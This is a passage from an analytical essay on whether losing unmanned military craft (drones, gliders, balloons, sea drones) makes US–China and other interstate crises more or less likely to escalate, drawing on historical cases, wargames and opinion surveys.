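The longest US–China test of this view began in 1964, when American Firebee drones started flying over southern China, partly to look for Chinese aid to North Vietnam. China announced in November that it had shot one down, and by the end of April 1965 it had claimed five. It displayed the wreckage in Beijing, where more than 30,000 people reportedly went to see it.

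US officials had decided in advance how to respond. An Air Force colonel involved in the programme recalled that if China announced a loss, officials were neither to deny nor acknowledge it. The White House press secretary said of the November shootdown, "This is the first I've heard about it." Lin-Greenberg found in the archives that the losses continued for years without the United States escalating in response.

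A missing pilot caused more trouble in February 1968, when Chinese fighters shot down an American Navy aircraft that had strayed close to Hainan, an island off southern China. President Lyndon Johnson met his advisers to consider a helicopter rescue with fighter cover. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara opposed it, putting the chance of a conflict with China at better than even. Johnson settled for a search by a reconnaissance aircraft that stayed just outside Chinese airspace. A government may send forces back into danger to find a lost crew, even when nobody wants revenge, but it can abandon a Firebee drone.

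Two years later a drone landed by parachute on Hainan itself, after its beacon failed on a flight towards North Vietnam and it ran out of fuel. Burr (2001), in *Reconnaissance Flights and Sino-American Relations*, describes how a Chinese air defence unit claimed to have shot it down and celebrated. American and Chinese ambassadors were due to meet in Warsaw within days, for talks that both governments hoped would improve relations. A State Department official advised the American ambassador not to apologise if the Chinese complained about the drone, but they never mentioned it.

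These cases fit the theory, but the missing crew is not the only possible explanation. The drones were on secret missions inside Chinese airspace, so Washington could hardly protest without admitting what they were doing there. It also did not retaliate militarily when China shot down crewed American aircraft in its airspace. Between 1962 and 1965, China brought down four more aircraft, U-2s flown by pilots from Taiwan for a joint programme with the United States. Washington could deny involvement in those flights, and National Security Adviser McGeorge Bundy told Johnson that Taiwan's willingness to take responsibility had kept the losses from having the political impact of the Powers affair.

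Other considerations can restrain a government that has lost a crew. In April 1969 North Korean fighters shot down an American EC-121 reconnaissance plane over the Sea of Japan, killing all 31 people aboard. President Richard Nixon wanted to retaliate, and his staff drafted a speech announcing an airstrike. He never gave it, largely because his advisers feared a second Asian war while American forces were fighting in Vietnam. Instead, the United States sent four aircraft carriers and many other ships towards North Korea and resumed its reconnaissance flights.

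Nixon's response to the 31 deaths was still far stronger than any response to the loss of a Firebee drone. But if the wider strategic situation led him to show restraint, similar pressures could explain some of the restraint after drone losses.

### The Global Hawk and the Black Sea collision

President Donald Trump gave the lack of a crew as his reason for restraint after Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk drone near the Strait of Hormuz on 20 June 2019. Washington said the drone had been over international waters, and Tehran said it had entered Iranian airspace. Trump approved strikes on three Iranian sites and then cancelled them. He wrote the next day that a general had told him, when he asked, that 150 people would die, which he considered "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone".

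The aircraft cost about $130 million, but that did not change Trump's mind. Lin-Greenberg notes that Trump said a person aboard would have made "a big, big difference". The United States carried out a cyberattack instead and imposed more sanctions. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) argues that because the Global Hawk was a drone, its loss did not start a wider war.

Iran appears to have made the same distinction. An Iranian commander said that Iran had chosen not to fire at an American patrol aircraft flying nearby with 35 people aboard.

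This is good evidence for the theory, but it also shows that the loss of a machine can bring a state close to retaliating with force. Trump had already approved the strikes and, by his own account, stopped them ten minutes before they were due. He changed his mind after comparing the loss of the drone with the number of Iranians likely to die, so he might have gone ahead with a plan to bomb an empty radar site.

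A collision over the Black Sea on 14 March 2023 caused a smaller crisis. Two Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper drone in international airspace and dumped fuel on it. According to the US military, one of them then struck the propeller, and the Reaper's operators had to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact. The United States summoned the Russian ambassador and released video from the drone, and the two defence ministers spoke by phone the next day. American drone flights resumed, though CNN reported that they moved farther south.

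The last comparable collision between American and Chinese aircraft was much harder to settle than the one in the Black Sea, in which no one died or was detained. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter hit an American EP-3 surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed on the island, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days while the two governments argued over an apology.

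Washington also had a strong reason to avoid fighting Russia during the war in Ukraine, regardless of what happened to the Reaper. Six months earlier, a Russian fighter had released a missile near a crewed British surveillance plane over the same sea. Nobody was hurt, and Britain publicly accepted Russia's explanation that the release was a technical malfunction. The absence of a crew probably made the Reaper incident easier to manage, but this one case is not enough to tell how much.

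### Israel's response to an Iranian drone

Wider records of drone incidents also suggest restraint. CSIS mapped known military incidents involving drones and found many more in the 2010s than in the 2000s, which it attributed partly to more conflicts between states and partly to the spread of drones. It concluded that governments generally see drones as less escalatory than crewed aircraft, citing incidents between Israel and Syria, between India and Pakistan, and in the Persian Gulf. Lin-Greenberg's dissertation describes a case from June 2017, when Pakistan shot down an Iranian drone and Iran made no public comment. A month earlier, Iran had threatened strikes inside Pakistan after militants based there attacked its security forces.

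The best-known exception is the February 2018 fighting in Syria, when Israel shot down an Iranian drone, bombed its base, T-4, and widened its attacks after losing an F-16. CSIS interprets the strike on the base as a sign that destroying the drone was not enough for Israel, because the loss was too minor to deter Iran from sending another.

That reading identifies a real danger. If losing a drone barely hurts its owner, a country that wants to stop such flights may attack something more valuable. That differs from the owner taking revenge for a lost drone. Iran, which owned this one, did not fight over its loss. It fired rockets at Israeli positions in the Golan Heights that May, after another Israeli strike on T-4 in April had killed several Iranians.

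Israel's conduct fits the theory fairly well, since its attacks grew after it lost a crewed aircraft. Alnajar notes that Israel reportedly destroyed more than half of Syria's air defences even though the F-16's pilot had survived, which matches the survey result for rescued pilots. Israel also had a practical reason to attack the defences that had just shot down one of its jets.

### Whether the evidence applies beyond the United States

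Most of the experimental evidence comes from Americans. The 28 wargame participants all played American planners, and none of them had to answer to voters. CNAS found one sign that the effect may be weaker outside the United States. Among 263 people in India, support for retaliation was somewhat higher after the loss of a crewed aircraft than of a drone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Indians were also much more willing than Americans to retaliate for a drone. CNAS thought that long experience of clashes with Pakistan might explain this.

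In the same study, the 102 experts from outside the United States answered much as the American experts did. But they had volunteered for a survey by a Washington think tank, so they may not resemble the officials who would advise a Chinese or Russian leader. Russia's behaviour in 2015 and Iran's in 2017 are probably better evidence that the pattern extends beyond Americans. Neither Lin-Greenberg's wargames nor the CNAS survey tested a group of Chinese officers.

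The choice of cases could also mislead. If leaders send drones only on missions that matter little, they will show restraint when they lose one. Lin-Greenberg replies that states use drones against major rivals and over serious disputes, including in the East and South China Seas. Within the same dispute, though, a drone and a crewed aircraft may still have different missions. But incident records can also understate restraint, because an owner who quietly accepts a loss may never report it. The wargames avoid both problems by keeping the mission the same, so they matter despite their small size.

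China challenged this view most directly in 2013. On 9 September a Chinese military drone flew near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims as the Diaoyu. Japan then prepared a policy allowing its forces to shoot down foreign drones that entered its airspace and ignored warnings. On 26 October a Chinese defence ministry spokesman, Geng Yansheng, said that shooting down Chinese aircraft would be a serious provocation and "an act of war of sorts", and that China would strike back.

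Geng was trying to deter Japan, so his words are weak evidence of what China would do. Governments often threaten more than they carry out, and China did not use force after losing its balloon in 2023. But Beijing had described the balloon as a civilian craft that had drifted off course, so backing down did not mean abandoning a military mission or a territorial claim. In contrast, if Japan shot down a Chinese drone over the Senkakus, it would be enforcing its claim to the islands, and China would have to choose between retaliating for a machine and breaking a public promise.

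## The view that unmanned craft invite more incidents

Lin-Greenberg's wargames and surveys tested how people respond to losing a single aircraft, but not how often such losses would happen. That frequency worries people who think drones make crises more likely. If losing a machine matters little, governments will send machines to places where they would not risk a crew, and rivals will feel freer to seize or destroy them. Each incident may be less dangerous than a clash over a crewed craft, but there may be enough additional incidents to increase the total danger.

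Lin-Greenberg accepts much of this, since he expects drones to bring more conflicts, though milder ones. As Alnajar points out, Lin-Greenberg also concedes in his book that drones leave rivals with fewer peaceful settlements they could both accept, presumably because a government that loses little by using force has less reason to compromise.

### Sending machines where crews would not go

The CNAS survey asked people whether they would send aircraft into disputed territory given a 50 per cent chance that the other side would shoot them down. Almost 70 per cent would send drones, and 38 per cent would send crewed aircraft, according to AFCEA's *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts*.

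The size of this gap is uncertain. The full report by CNAS puts the American public's support for deployment at almost 52 per cent for drones and about 10 points lower for crewed aircraft. But it also describes the public's 27-point gap on shooting down a rival's aircraft as "much smaller" than the gap on deployment. These can't both be right, so the 10-point figure may be a mistake. In all three groups that CNAS surveyed, support for deployment was significantly higher for drones.

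Officials seem to share this preference. In *Weird Birds*, Schulman (2018) drew on experience in the Obama administration to describe how senior civilians talked about drones. Colleagues would have raised their eyebrows if a senior civilian had suggested moving an F-35 fighter or a special forces team to a particular mission, but they practically expected someone to suggest a drone.

That does not prove that drones lead to more military action overall. Schulman cites another survey in which Americans preferred unmanned to crewed uses of force, but this preference did not necessarily make them more willing to use force in general. Replacing a crewed flight with a drone removes a risk to the crew, but extra drone flights add chances for an incident.

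### When more incidents outweigh a lower risk

Suppose two rivals have 10 incidents a year involving crewed aircraft, and each incident has a 2 per cent chance of escalating into something serious. The rivals can then expect 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 escalations a year, or one every five years. Now suppose drones replace all the crewed aircraft, and the chance of escalation falls to 0.5 per cent per incident. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

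| Invented case | Incidents a year | Chance that each escalates | Expected escalations a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft | 10 | 2% | 0.2 | 18% |
| Drones, few incidents | 20 | 0.5% | 0.1 | 10% |
| Drones, break-even | 40 | 0.5% | 0.2 | 18% |
| Drones, many incidents | 60 | 0.5% | 0.3 | 26% |

The overall risk of escalation stays the same if the number of incidents grows by the same factor as the risk of each falls. Here each drone incident is a quarter as likely to escalate, so drones make the rivals safer if there are fewer than 40 incidents a year and less safe if there are more.

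In the example, if escalation after a drone incident did half as much damage on average as escalation after a crewed one, there could be 80 drone incidents a year before the expected damage exceeded that from crewed aircraft. If the drones flew in addition to the crewed aircraft, there would be no break-even point, because the original 0.2 escalations a year would remain and every drone incident would add to them. If drones replaced only some of the crewed aircraft, each crewed incident avoided would offset four drone incidents.

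The example also treats each incident as independent of the last. But repeated losses might exhaust a government's patience and make the next incident more dangerous, or both sides might learn from them how to handle it.

### Seizures since 2016

Sam Tangredi, a professor at the US Naval War College, treated China's seizure of the glider as a grey-zone action and expected more like it. In an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, he wrote that China usually leaves harassment at sea to its maritime militia, fishing vessels under local government control. This time a navy ship acted openly, which he considered an escalation. China gained a chance to examine the glider and learn its radio frequencies, which might help the Chinese navy jam or deceive others like it. China then returned the glider, and the public soon lost interest.

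Tangredi called this "catch and release". He proposed a tariff on selected Chinese electronic goods, high enough to send a message but not to start a war. The tariff would have made seizures more costly for China, but it would also have turned a dispute over one glider into a trade dispute, and might not have restrained a captain who was acting on his own.

The later Chinese retrievals fit his prediction only loosely. In June 2024, Chinese state media reported that an American military aircraft had repeatedly dropped electronic devices near Second Thomas Shoal, a reef where the Philippines keeps a small garrison on a grounded ship. The China Coast Guard collected the devices. According to *Suspected US submarine detection condemned* (Jiang, 2024), they carried labels from Ultra Electronics, which makes submarine-detection equipment and works for the US Navy. They were probably sonobuoys,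 floating sensors that listen for submarines and radio what they hear to an aircraft. Navies treat sonobuoys as disposable, so the United States probably lost nothing it expected to recover.

China's justification had changed more than its conduct. In 2016 it said that its sailors had removed a possible danger to shipping. In 2024 a defence ministry spokesman, Wu Qian, said that China's law enforcement and "identification and verification" near the shoal were "completely legitimate and lawful". Wu's argument could apply to any foreign device in waters that China claims, not only to those that might endanger ships.

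In October 2024 China's Ministry of State Security announced that it had seized several kinds of foreign spying device near the Chinese coast. Some sat on the seabed, collecting data on the water and watching passing ships. Others drifted, and a third type, which the ministry called "lighthouses", appeared to guide foreign submarines. The ministry named no country, though The Maritime Executive's *China Claims Discovery of Seabed Spying Devices* (2024) noted that publicly known American programmes matched the descriptions. It is hard to tell whether seizures were becoming more common without knowing who owned the devices or how many there were. The ministry may just have started to publicise them.

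Iran provides a clearer case of repeated seizures. On 29 August 2022, a support ship of Iran's Revolutionary Guard seized an American Saildrone Explorer, an unmanned surface vessel, in the Persian Gulf and released it four hours later. On 1 September, the Iranian frigate *Jamaran* seized two more in the Red Sea. It held them for 18 hours, and their cameras were missing when it returned them, according to The Iran Primer, though an American official could not say whether Iran had taken the cameras. Janes reported that Iranian television showed sailors pushing the craft off the frigate's deck into the sea.

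Iran's explanation resembled China's in 2016. Iranian state television said the frigate had twice warned an American destroyer and then seized the craft "to prevent possible accidents" (AFP's *Iran briefly seizes two US Navy drone vessels in Red Sea* (2022)). The US Navy replied that the craft were unarmed and had been at least four nautical miles from the nearest shipping lane (NAVCENT's *U.S. Navy Statement on Iranian Incident in Red Sea* (2022)).

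These seizures support both sides of the argument. Nobody fired, and Iran returned all three craft within a day. But after the first release Iran made a second seizure, which involved more craft and lasted longer. The apparent risk also depends heavily on the period chosen. Counting only the week of the seizures would suggest that Iran seized sea drones every few days, but Al Arabiya's *US Navy says vessels seized by Iran were unarmed* (2022) reported that the US Navy had operated the vessels in the southern Red Sea for more than 200 consecutive days without incident.

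### More drones around the South China Sea

The number of American drones near China has grown. The South China Sea Strategic Situation Probing Initiative (SCSPI), a think tank in Beijing, uses public data to count American reconnaissance flights over the South China Sea. It found about 1,000 sorties in 2024 (Global Times, 2025) and about 1,200 in 2025. SCSPI's *An Incomplete Report on US Military Activities in the South China Sea* (2026) attributes the increase mainly to drones and to air bases in the Philippines. *US presence in South China Sea noted* (Li, 2026) reports that large drones accounted for about 30 per cent of the sorties. That would be roughly 360 flights a year, or about one a day.

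SCSPI's *Large U.S. UAVs Increasingly Becoming the Mainstay for Close-in Reconnaissance Against China* (2025) suggested that drones may eventually fly as often as large crewed reconnaissance aircraft. The US Navy bases its high-altitude Triton drones on Guam and Okinawa, and Reaper drones operate from Okinawa and the Philippines. In November 2025 the Marine Corps sent more Reapers to the Philippines, and the White House defended the deployment by calling China's maritime rhetoric "increasingly coercive" (*White House Calls China's South China Sea Claims 'Increasingly Coercive'* (2025)).

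SCSPI strongly opposes these flights and describes its own figures as incomplete. Its count has not risen steadily. RANE (2026) cited a fall from 102 sorties in January 2026 to 72 in February, when the United States was moving forces to the Middle East.

It is also unclear how far the drones are replacing crewed missions. The United States carried out two public "freedom of navigation" operations in the South China Sea in 2025, down from six in 2023, according to Zhang (2026), in *US shifts South China Sea reconnaissance towards drones, Philippines*. In these operations, warships sail close to disputed features to challenge China's claims. Having fewer warships near disputed reefs lowers the chance of a collision that kills sailors, which could offset some of the risk from additional drone flights. But the rise in total reconnaissance sorties suggests that at least some of the drone flights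 add to crewed missions rather than replace them.

Subic Bay News reports that Washington has also supplied Philippine forces with unmanned surface vessels. If a Chinese ship seized one, it would be taking an American-made craft from a country the United States is bound by treaty to defend. Manila and Washington would then have to agree on how seriously to treat the loss.

China is sending out more unmanned craft too. Japan's defence ministry detected 30 Chinese drones in the year to March 2025, more than the 26 in the previous eleven years combined (The Japan Times, 2025). In the following six months, Chinese drones flew between Taiwan and the Japanese island of Yonaguni more often than in the same period a year earlier (Japan's Ministry of Defense, 2025). Philippine fishermen have found a Chinese underwater drone (Australian Naval Institute, *Chinese drone in Philippine waters*), and the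 Philippine coast guard has reported a Chinese ship that can control more than 50 unmanned craft at once (Lopez).

A large Chinese military drone made at least 23 flights over the South China Sea while broadcasting the identities of other aircraft, including a British Typhoon fighter, according to a Reuters analysis published by The Jerusalem Post. This practice could weaken the restraint that comes from knowing that nobody is aboard, because an air defence officer who believed the signal might treat the drone as a crewed aircraft. The greater danger is that officers who grow used to such signals will assume that a crewed aircraft is a drone and shoot it down.

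### A private sea drone and a Chinese destroyer

On 16 June 2026 a Lightfish, a small American sea drone, filmed a Chinese Type 052D guided-missile destroyer about 105 kilometres northwest of Luzon, inside the Philippines' EEZ. The drone's maker, the Californian company Seasats, said it believed no private American firm had recorded such footage before. A Lightfish costs about $240,000, while the destroyer is a billion-dollar ship. One or two people can launch the drone, which can operate for months. Seasats said its craft had met Chinese warships several times before, according to The Straits Times' *Commercial sea drone captures footage of Chinese warship in Philippine waters* (2026).

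The Philippine embassy in Washington urged all parties to avoid actions that would raise tensions. On 30 July, the day after the footage became public, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning warned against dangerous approaches to Chinese naval vessels (Xinhua, *China warns against dangerous approaches to naval vessels*, 2026). No seizure or collision appears to have followed.

Unlike the drone in the 2016 case, this one belonged to a company. If Seasats chose to approach the destroyer on its own, Washington had no chance to weigh the risk beforehand. Sovereign immunity covers government craft, so it would probably not protect the drone. But Seasats has recently won more than $100 million in American government contracts, and some Lightfish have carried electronic warfare and signals intelligence equipment. A Chinese captain could reasonably suspect that the drone was operating for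 the US Navy, and would have to decide quickly whether it was carrying a camera or a bomb.

### Whether repetition teaches restraint

Frequent minor incidents might also make later ones safer. Each incident gives each government evidence of what the other will tolerate, and over time they may develop unwritten rules. They might expect, for instance, that a navy that seizes an unarmed craft will return it within days, and that the owner will protest but not retaliate. In an early example from the 1960s, China shot down American drones over its territory for years, and the United States accepted the losses.

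Even SCSPI, a critic of American policy, has found some evidence of recent American caution around China. *An Incomplete Report on US Military Activities in the South China Sea*, its report on 2024, credited the United States with "greater risk-control awareness" and fewer provocative reconnaissance flights. But SCSPI's next report, as quoted by Zhang, warned that front-line American operations might become "increasingly aggressive and provocative".

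Unwritten rules can form only if both sides know what happened. If China quietly removes a device from the seabed and its owner assumes the device has failed, neither government learns how the other would respond to an acknowledged seizure. Two governments can also draw different lessons from the same incident. If one side seizes a craft and soon returns it, the owner may conclude that its rival wants to avoid trouble, while the rival concludes that it can take the next craft without consequences. They might discover the misunderstanding only when one of them seizes something more valuable.

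Better records could help settle the question. In June 2026 the conflict-monitoring group ACLED extended its data to maritime incidents in the South China Sea. Su Mon and Buenaventura (2026), in *As South China Sea confrontations ramp up*, count 3 collisions, 16 confrontations and 56 cases of harassment between January 2025 and late May 2026. Confrontations include seizures of equipment, boardings and the use of water cannon. They conclude that all sides have largely avoided force but the risk of miscalculation has increased.

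These totals do not separate incidents involving unmanned craft from the rest or show how many craft operated without trouble. To compare the two views, researchers would need to know how many hours crewed and unmanned craft spent near a rival's forces, since a Triton can fly for more than 30 hours on a single sortie. They would also need a record of every interception, seizure and loss, including those that governments kept quiet, and of what each government did in the following weeks. They would need to know, too, whether each unmanned mission replaced a crewed one.

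If rivals are learning unwritten rules, the share of incidents that escalate should fall as the same two countries gain experience, and their responses should become more predictable. Even then, the argument about frequency would be right if the number of incidents grew faster than that share fell, as in the invented example with 60 drone incidents a year.

Even with good records, a long calm period may prove little because serious escalation is rare. After 20 drone incidents in a row without escalation, the risk per incident could still be almost 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Researchers would need about 150 quiet incidents to be equally confident that the risk was below 2 per cent, and about 600 for 0.5 per cent. These figures assume a constant risk, which is unlikely if navies replace unarmed gliders with larger, armed craft.

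## The view that publicity and unclear purpose matter more than the missing crew

Both of these views are based on the missing crew, as a reason for restraint in one and a temptation in the other. But the missing crew can't explain why the disputes over the glider and the balloon went so differently, since nobody was aboard either one. China returned the glider after five days, while the balloon dispute kept the American secretary of state out of Beijing for more than four months.

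A third view puts more weight on what the public could see and what each government believed about the other's purpose. The public could not see the glider, and the two governments were already in contact by the time the Pentagon announced the loss. The balloon drifted across the United States in daylight while members of Congress demanded that Biden shoot it down.

The earlier Chinese balloons are probably the best evidence that publicity mattered, because they caused no dispute while the public did not know about them. The comparison is imperfect because NORAD had not detected those flights either, and the Pentagon said the 2023 balloon was staying longer. Tyler Jost, a political scientist at Brown University, told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that the United States would not accept spying "in such a flagrant manner" that ordinary citizens could look up and see it.

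### The Hainan collision

On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 collided with a Chinese fighter in international airspace off Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot, Wang Wei. The damaged EP-3 landed without permission at a military airfield on the island, and China detained the 24 crew members.

Each government blamed the other's pilot. President Jiang Zemin demanded an apology from President George W. Bush, who had been in office for ten weeks. China released the crew after 11 days, shortly after Washington sent a letter saying it was "very sorry", according to Gallup's *Public Sees U.S. as Winner in Standoff With China*. The letter expressed sorrow for the pilot's death and the unauthorised landing, but did not accept blame for the collision. The historian John Delury told ChinaFile (2023) that the wording was intensely scrutinised in both English and Chinese. Beijing could present the letter as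 an apology, while Washington could say it had not apologised for the surveillance flight.

China kept the plane until July and sent it back in pieces. The United States offered to reimburse China's costs, but China had demanded far more, and Delury said it never cashed the cheque.

| Feature | Hainan, 2001 | Glider, 2016 | Balloon, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | One Chinese pilot | None | None |
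| Detainees | 24 Americans | None | None |
| Place | Air above China's EEZ, then a Chinese airfield | The Philippines' EEZ | Airspace over the United States |
| Public visibility | Collision out of sight, but detention in the news for 11 days | Seizure out of sight, announced the next day | Craft visible from the ground for days |
| Who held the craft or wreckage | China, for three months | China, for five days | The United States, which kept it |
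| Political calendar | New American president; Beijing bidding for the 2008 Olympics | Outgoing president, with his successor posting on Twitter | Blinken about to visit Beijing; Republicans newly in control of the House |
| Time to settlement | 11 days for the crew, three months for the plane | Five days | No formal settlement; visit delayed by 133 days |

The Hainan incident was probably the most dangerous of the three while it lasted, yet the crew were home in less than two weeks. If the absence of a crew were the main reason such disputes stay small, Hainan should have been by far the worst.

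However, the settlement times measure different things, because a detained crew puts pressure on both governments to settle quickly, whereas a postponed visit has no deadline. After the Hainan collision, China took three months to return the plane, and the Pentagon restricted military exchanges with China for months afterwards. Measured this way, the collision and the balloon disrupted relations for similar periods. The comparison shows that a dispute over an unmanned platform can last about as long as one over a fatal collision, but not that the balloon did more damage.

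The glider case also became public, and Trump accused China of theft before it had returned the craft, so publicity alone can't explain the difference. The timing of the publicity may have mattered more. Obama had no visible decision to make, because the Chinese navy had already taken the glider when Americans heard about it, and within a day the Pentagon announced that China would give it back. In 2023 the public watched the balloon for two days while Biden appeared to do nothing.

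### How an unclear purpose can calm or alarm

In 2016 China said its sailors had removed a hazard to shipping, which allowed it to return the glider without admitting that it had taken American property on purpose. The United States rejected the claim but got the glider back. A face-saving explanation can work even if the other government doesn't believe it, as long as that government gets enough of what it wants.

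China gave a similar explanation for the balloon and expressed regret. Susan Thornton, a former acting assistant secretary of state for East Asia, told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that she could not recall another statement of regret from the Chinese foreign ministry's podium in her career. She thought Beijing was trying to save Blinken's visit. Jost replied that the regret was hard to take seriously because it came with a "boldfaced lie" about the balloon's purpose.

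Thornton and Jost could both be right, since Beijing may have wanted to calm the dispute while still hiding a surveillance programme. China's explanation for the balloon worked less well than its explanation in 2016, partly because China had nothing to offer with it. In 2016 it could hand back the glider, but it may have been unable to turn the balloon round. China later asked for the balloon back, according to Boise State University. Agreeing would have required Washington to give up its best evidence of the balloon's purpose.

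China also gave its explanation too late. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, asked in The Christian Science Monitor's *Balloon burst hopes for US-China trust-building. What now?* why Chinese officials had not told the Americans that the balloon had drifted. An early warning would have been more convincing because it would have drawn attention to a craft that the Americans might otherwise have missed. After the Pentagon's announcement, China had reason to call it a weather balloon whether or not it was one.

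China's explanation for the balloon was also easier to check. In 2016 the main doubt was about why the sailors had taken the glider, which was hard to verify. In 2023 the doubt was about equipment that a U-2 could photograph and divers could recover. Examining equipment may disprove a claim about what it does, but a claim about intentions can remain plausible for years.

An unexplained craft is more likely to cause alarm if it belongs to a rival and is near something valuable, because the worst explanation is then more serious. China said that the second balloon, over Latin America, had also strayed off course. That flight was also public and crossed other countries' territory, but no comparable dispute followed. The governments below it were not China's military rivals and had no nuclear missile fields for it to observe.

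In the Hainan case, both governments knew that the EP-3 was a surveillance plane. It remained unclear who had caused the collision, and the letter left that question open. Vagueness about blame may therefore do more to settle a dispute than doubt about a craft's purpose.

### Experiments on provocation

*Coercion and Provocation* (Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang, 2019) reviews historical crises and concludes that incidents cause more anger when they are fatal, public, apparently deliberate and not followed by an apology. It also concludes that people can be provoked before the facts are clear. When the American battleship *Maine* sank in Havana harbour in 1898, the American public was outraged even though nobody knew whether the cause was an accident or a Spanish attack. These examples support the view that publicity and doubt matter, but most come from famous disputes, and incidents that passed quietly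 are easier to overlook.

They then ran an experiment with 1,761 Americans recruited online in February 2016. Everyone read about a tense dispute between the United States and China over access to the East China Sea. One group read nothing more, and each of the other groups read about a different incident.

| What respondents read | Support for using force to assert American claims |
|---|---|
| No incident | 40% |
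| A Chinese plane makes dangerous passes and nearly hits an American one | 46% |
| The same passes end in a collision that kills the American pilot | 58% |
| China shoots down an American plane and kills the pilot | 64% |
| An American pilot dies when his plane crashes in a storm | No significant rise |

The comparison between the near miss and the collision is the most useful because the Chinese pilot behaves the same way in both, and only chance leads to a crash and a death in the second. The collision raised support for force by 12 percentage points, which counts against the idea that publicity and purpose matter more than lives. But the storm had no such effect, so a death seems to provoke people only if they can blame a rival for it.

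With about 350 people in each group, the six-point gap between the near miss and no incident could be due to chance. The experiment also didn't include an unmanned aircraft or vary how public the incident was, so it can't show whether people would be angrier about a balloon they could see than about a death they didn't see.

The Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* tested the effect of publicity more directly. Its 2022 survey covered 10,852 people in 11 countries, including Japan, India, Australia and the Philippines. Most read that their country's ship and a Chinese ship had accidentally collided at sea, and that the governments were handling the crisis in secret. They gave their views, then answered again after learning that China had made the crisis public through an official threat, a wave of online anger or street protests.

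Publicity made nearly 20 per cent more favourable to sending military reinforcements and 17 per cent less favourable, a net shift of only about three points. The effect was clearer among specialists. Chubb (2024), in *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, put a similar crisis to 799 international affairs experts in nine countries, including the United States. After China went public, the experts thought it more likely to use force, and were more likely to move towards a military response than towards compromise.

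Both surveys were about what happens when Beijing rallies its own citizens against another country. A foreign craft that people can see overhead creates a different kind of publicity, which could have a larger effect.

### Chinese opinion and room to back down

Chinese leaders do not face competitive national elections, but experiments suggest that public anger can still harm them politically. *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports two survey experiments and a study of opinion around American naval patrols in the South China Sea. It found that when leaders point to a foreign provocation, real or exaggerated, the public disapproves more if no tough action follows. Complaining about a provocation can therefore make it harder for a leader to compromise.

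Jessica Chen Weiss, one of the researchers, described related results in a talk. Chinese internet users disapproved more of their government after reminders that American bombers and reconnaissance planes had defied Chinese warnings. Weiss also reports in *Public Opinion and Escalation in the East and South China Sea* that approval dipped after American patrols on 27 October 2015 and 30 January 2016. Other news might explain one dip, but it is less likely to explain similar dips after both patrols.

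Disapproval did not force Beijing to act, however. Its official response to the October patrol was mild despite nationalist outrage online, as the title of Chubb's *Why Was China's Response to U.S. South China Sea Patrols So Mild?* suggests. Beijing can also try to limit the anger. Good Authority reported that in July 2016, five months before the glider seizure, Chinese censors were restraining the most extreme online calls for war over the South China Sea.

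The wording of a threat affects how much public approval a government loses by abandoning it. Weiss and Allan Dafoe tested this in two experiments in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*. Chinese citizens disapproved more when their government did nothing after explicitly threatening force, but they approved of vague threats even when these proved empty. Beijing's talk of "necessary measures" after losing the balloon was vague, but its 2013 warning to Japan about shooting down drones was explicit and would be harder to abandon.

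Leaders can also make retreat more acceptable to the public. In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2017) report a 2015 survey experiment in China about an imagined conflict with Japan. They identified four approaches that might reduce public demands for force: threatening economic sanctions instead, appealing to China's identity as a peaceful country, accepting United Nations mediation, and stressing the economic cost of war. American military threats risked making the public more hostile and de-escalation harder.

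That last result is a reason to doubt Kraska and Pedrozo's advice, given after the glider seizure, to treat future interference as a hostile act. A warning that the US would do so might deter a Chinese captain from seizing a craft, but if he had already taken it, the warning could make returning it look like surrender. Giving the warning privately might partly avoid this.

The cover story that angered Americans in 2023 may also have made it easier for Beijing not to retaliate. An unclear purpose can thus alarm one country while helping the other avoid escalation.

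### What Americans thought of the balloon

In a YouGov (2023) survey of 1,500 American adults between 11 and 14 February, 79 per cent thought shooting down the balloon was the right decision and 7 per cent thought it was wrong. Respondents disagreed more about the timing.

| Survey, February 2023 | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 February, 1,000 registered voters | Should Biden have ordered the balloon shot down before it entered American airspace? | 59% yes, 20% no |
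| 11–14 February, 1,500 adults | Was it right to wait until the balloon was over water? | 55% right, about a third wrong |
| 21–23 February, 1,023 likely voters | Was it right to wait, given the risk from debris and the chance that China would gather more intelligence? | 50% right, 42% wrong |

The first result comes from *Scott Rasmussen's Number of the Day for February 20, 2023* (Rasmussen, 2023) and the last from *Spy Balloon & UFOs* (Echelon Insights, 2023). They do not necessarily conflict, because a voter could have wanted the military to shoot the balloon down before it reached Alaska and still have thought it right to wait once it was over people's homes.

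Party loyalty explains much of the disagreement. In the late February survey, 66 per cent of Republicans and those leaning Republican thought it was wrong to wait before shooting down the balloon, compared with 21 per cent of Democrats and those leaning Democratic. The balloon's visibility gave Biden's opponents something to criticise, so the anger was partly about him as well as China.

Several days after Biden said the three objects shot down later were probably not spy craft, 42 per cent of voters still thought a foreign government had most likely flown them, while 14 per cent chose hobbyists and 4 per cent a business. Biden's reassurance evidently had limited effect after the public had seen one real intruder.

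Evidence of political damage to Biden is harder to find. AP-NORC's *Approval of Biden’s foreign policy performance remains stable* (2023) reported that 58 per cent disapproved of his handling of relations with China, but also that his overall approval had risen from 41 to 45 per cent in a month. By contrast, Gallup found that 71 per cent of Americans approved of Bush's handling of the Hainan dispute, but it asked a narrower question and did so after the crew had come home.

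Both incidents coincided with harsher views of China. The share of Americans who called it an enemy rose from 13 per cent in May 2000 to 25 per cent in April 2001. That share reached 43 per cent in YouGov's 2023 balloon survey, the highest since Trump's first term began. But more than three-quarters of American adults had already viewed China unfavourably since 2020, according to a Pew survey cited by Boise State University.

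One Gallup poll from 2001 supports the view that people care much less about machines than crews. When the 24 American crew members were home but their EP-3 was still in China, 59 per cent of respondents said maintaining relations with China mattered more than getting the plane back, while 37 per cent put the plane first.

### Too many differences between the cases

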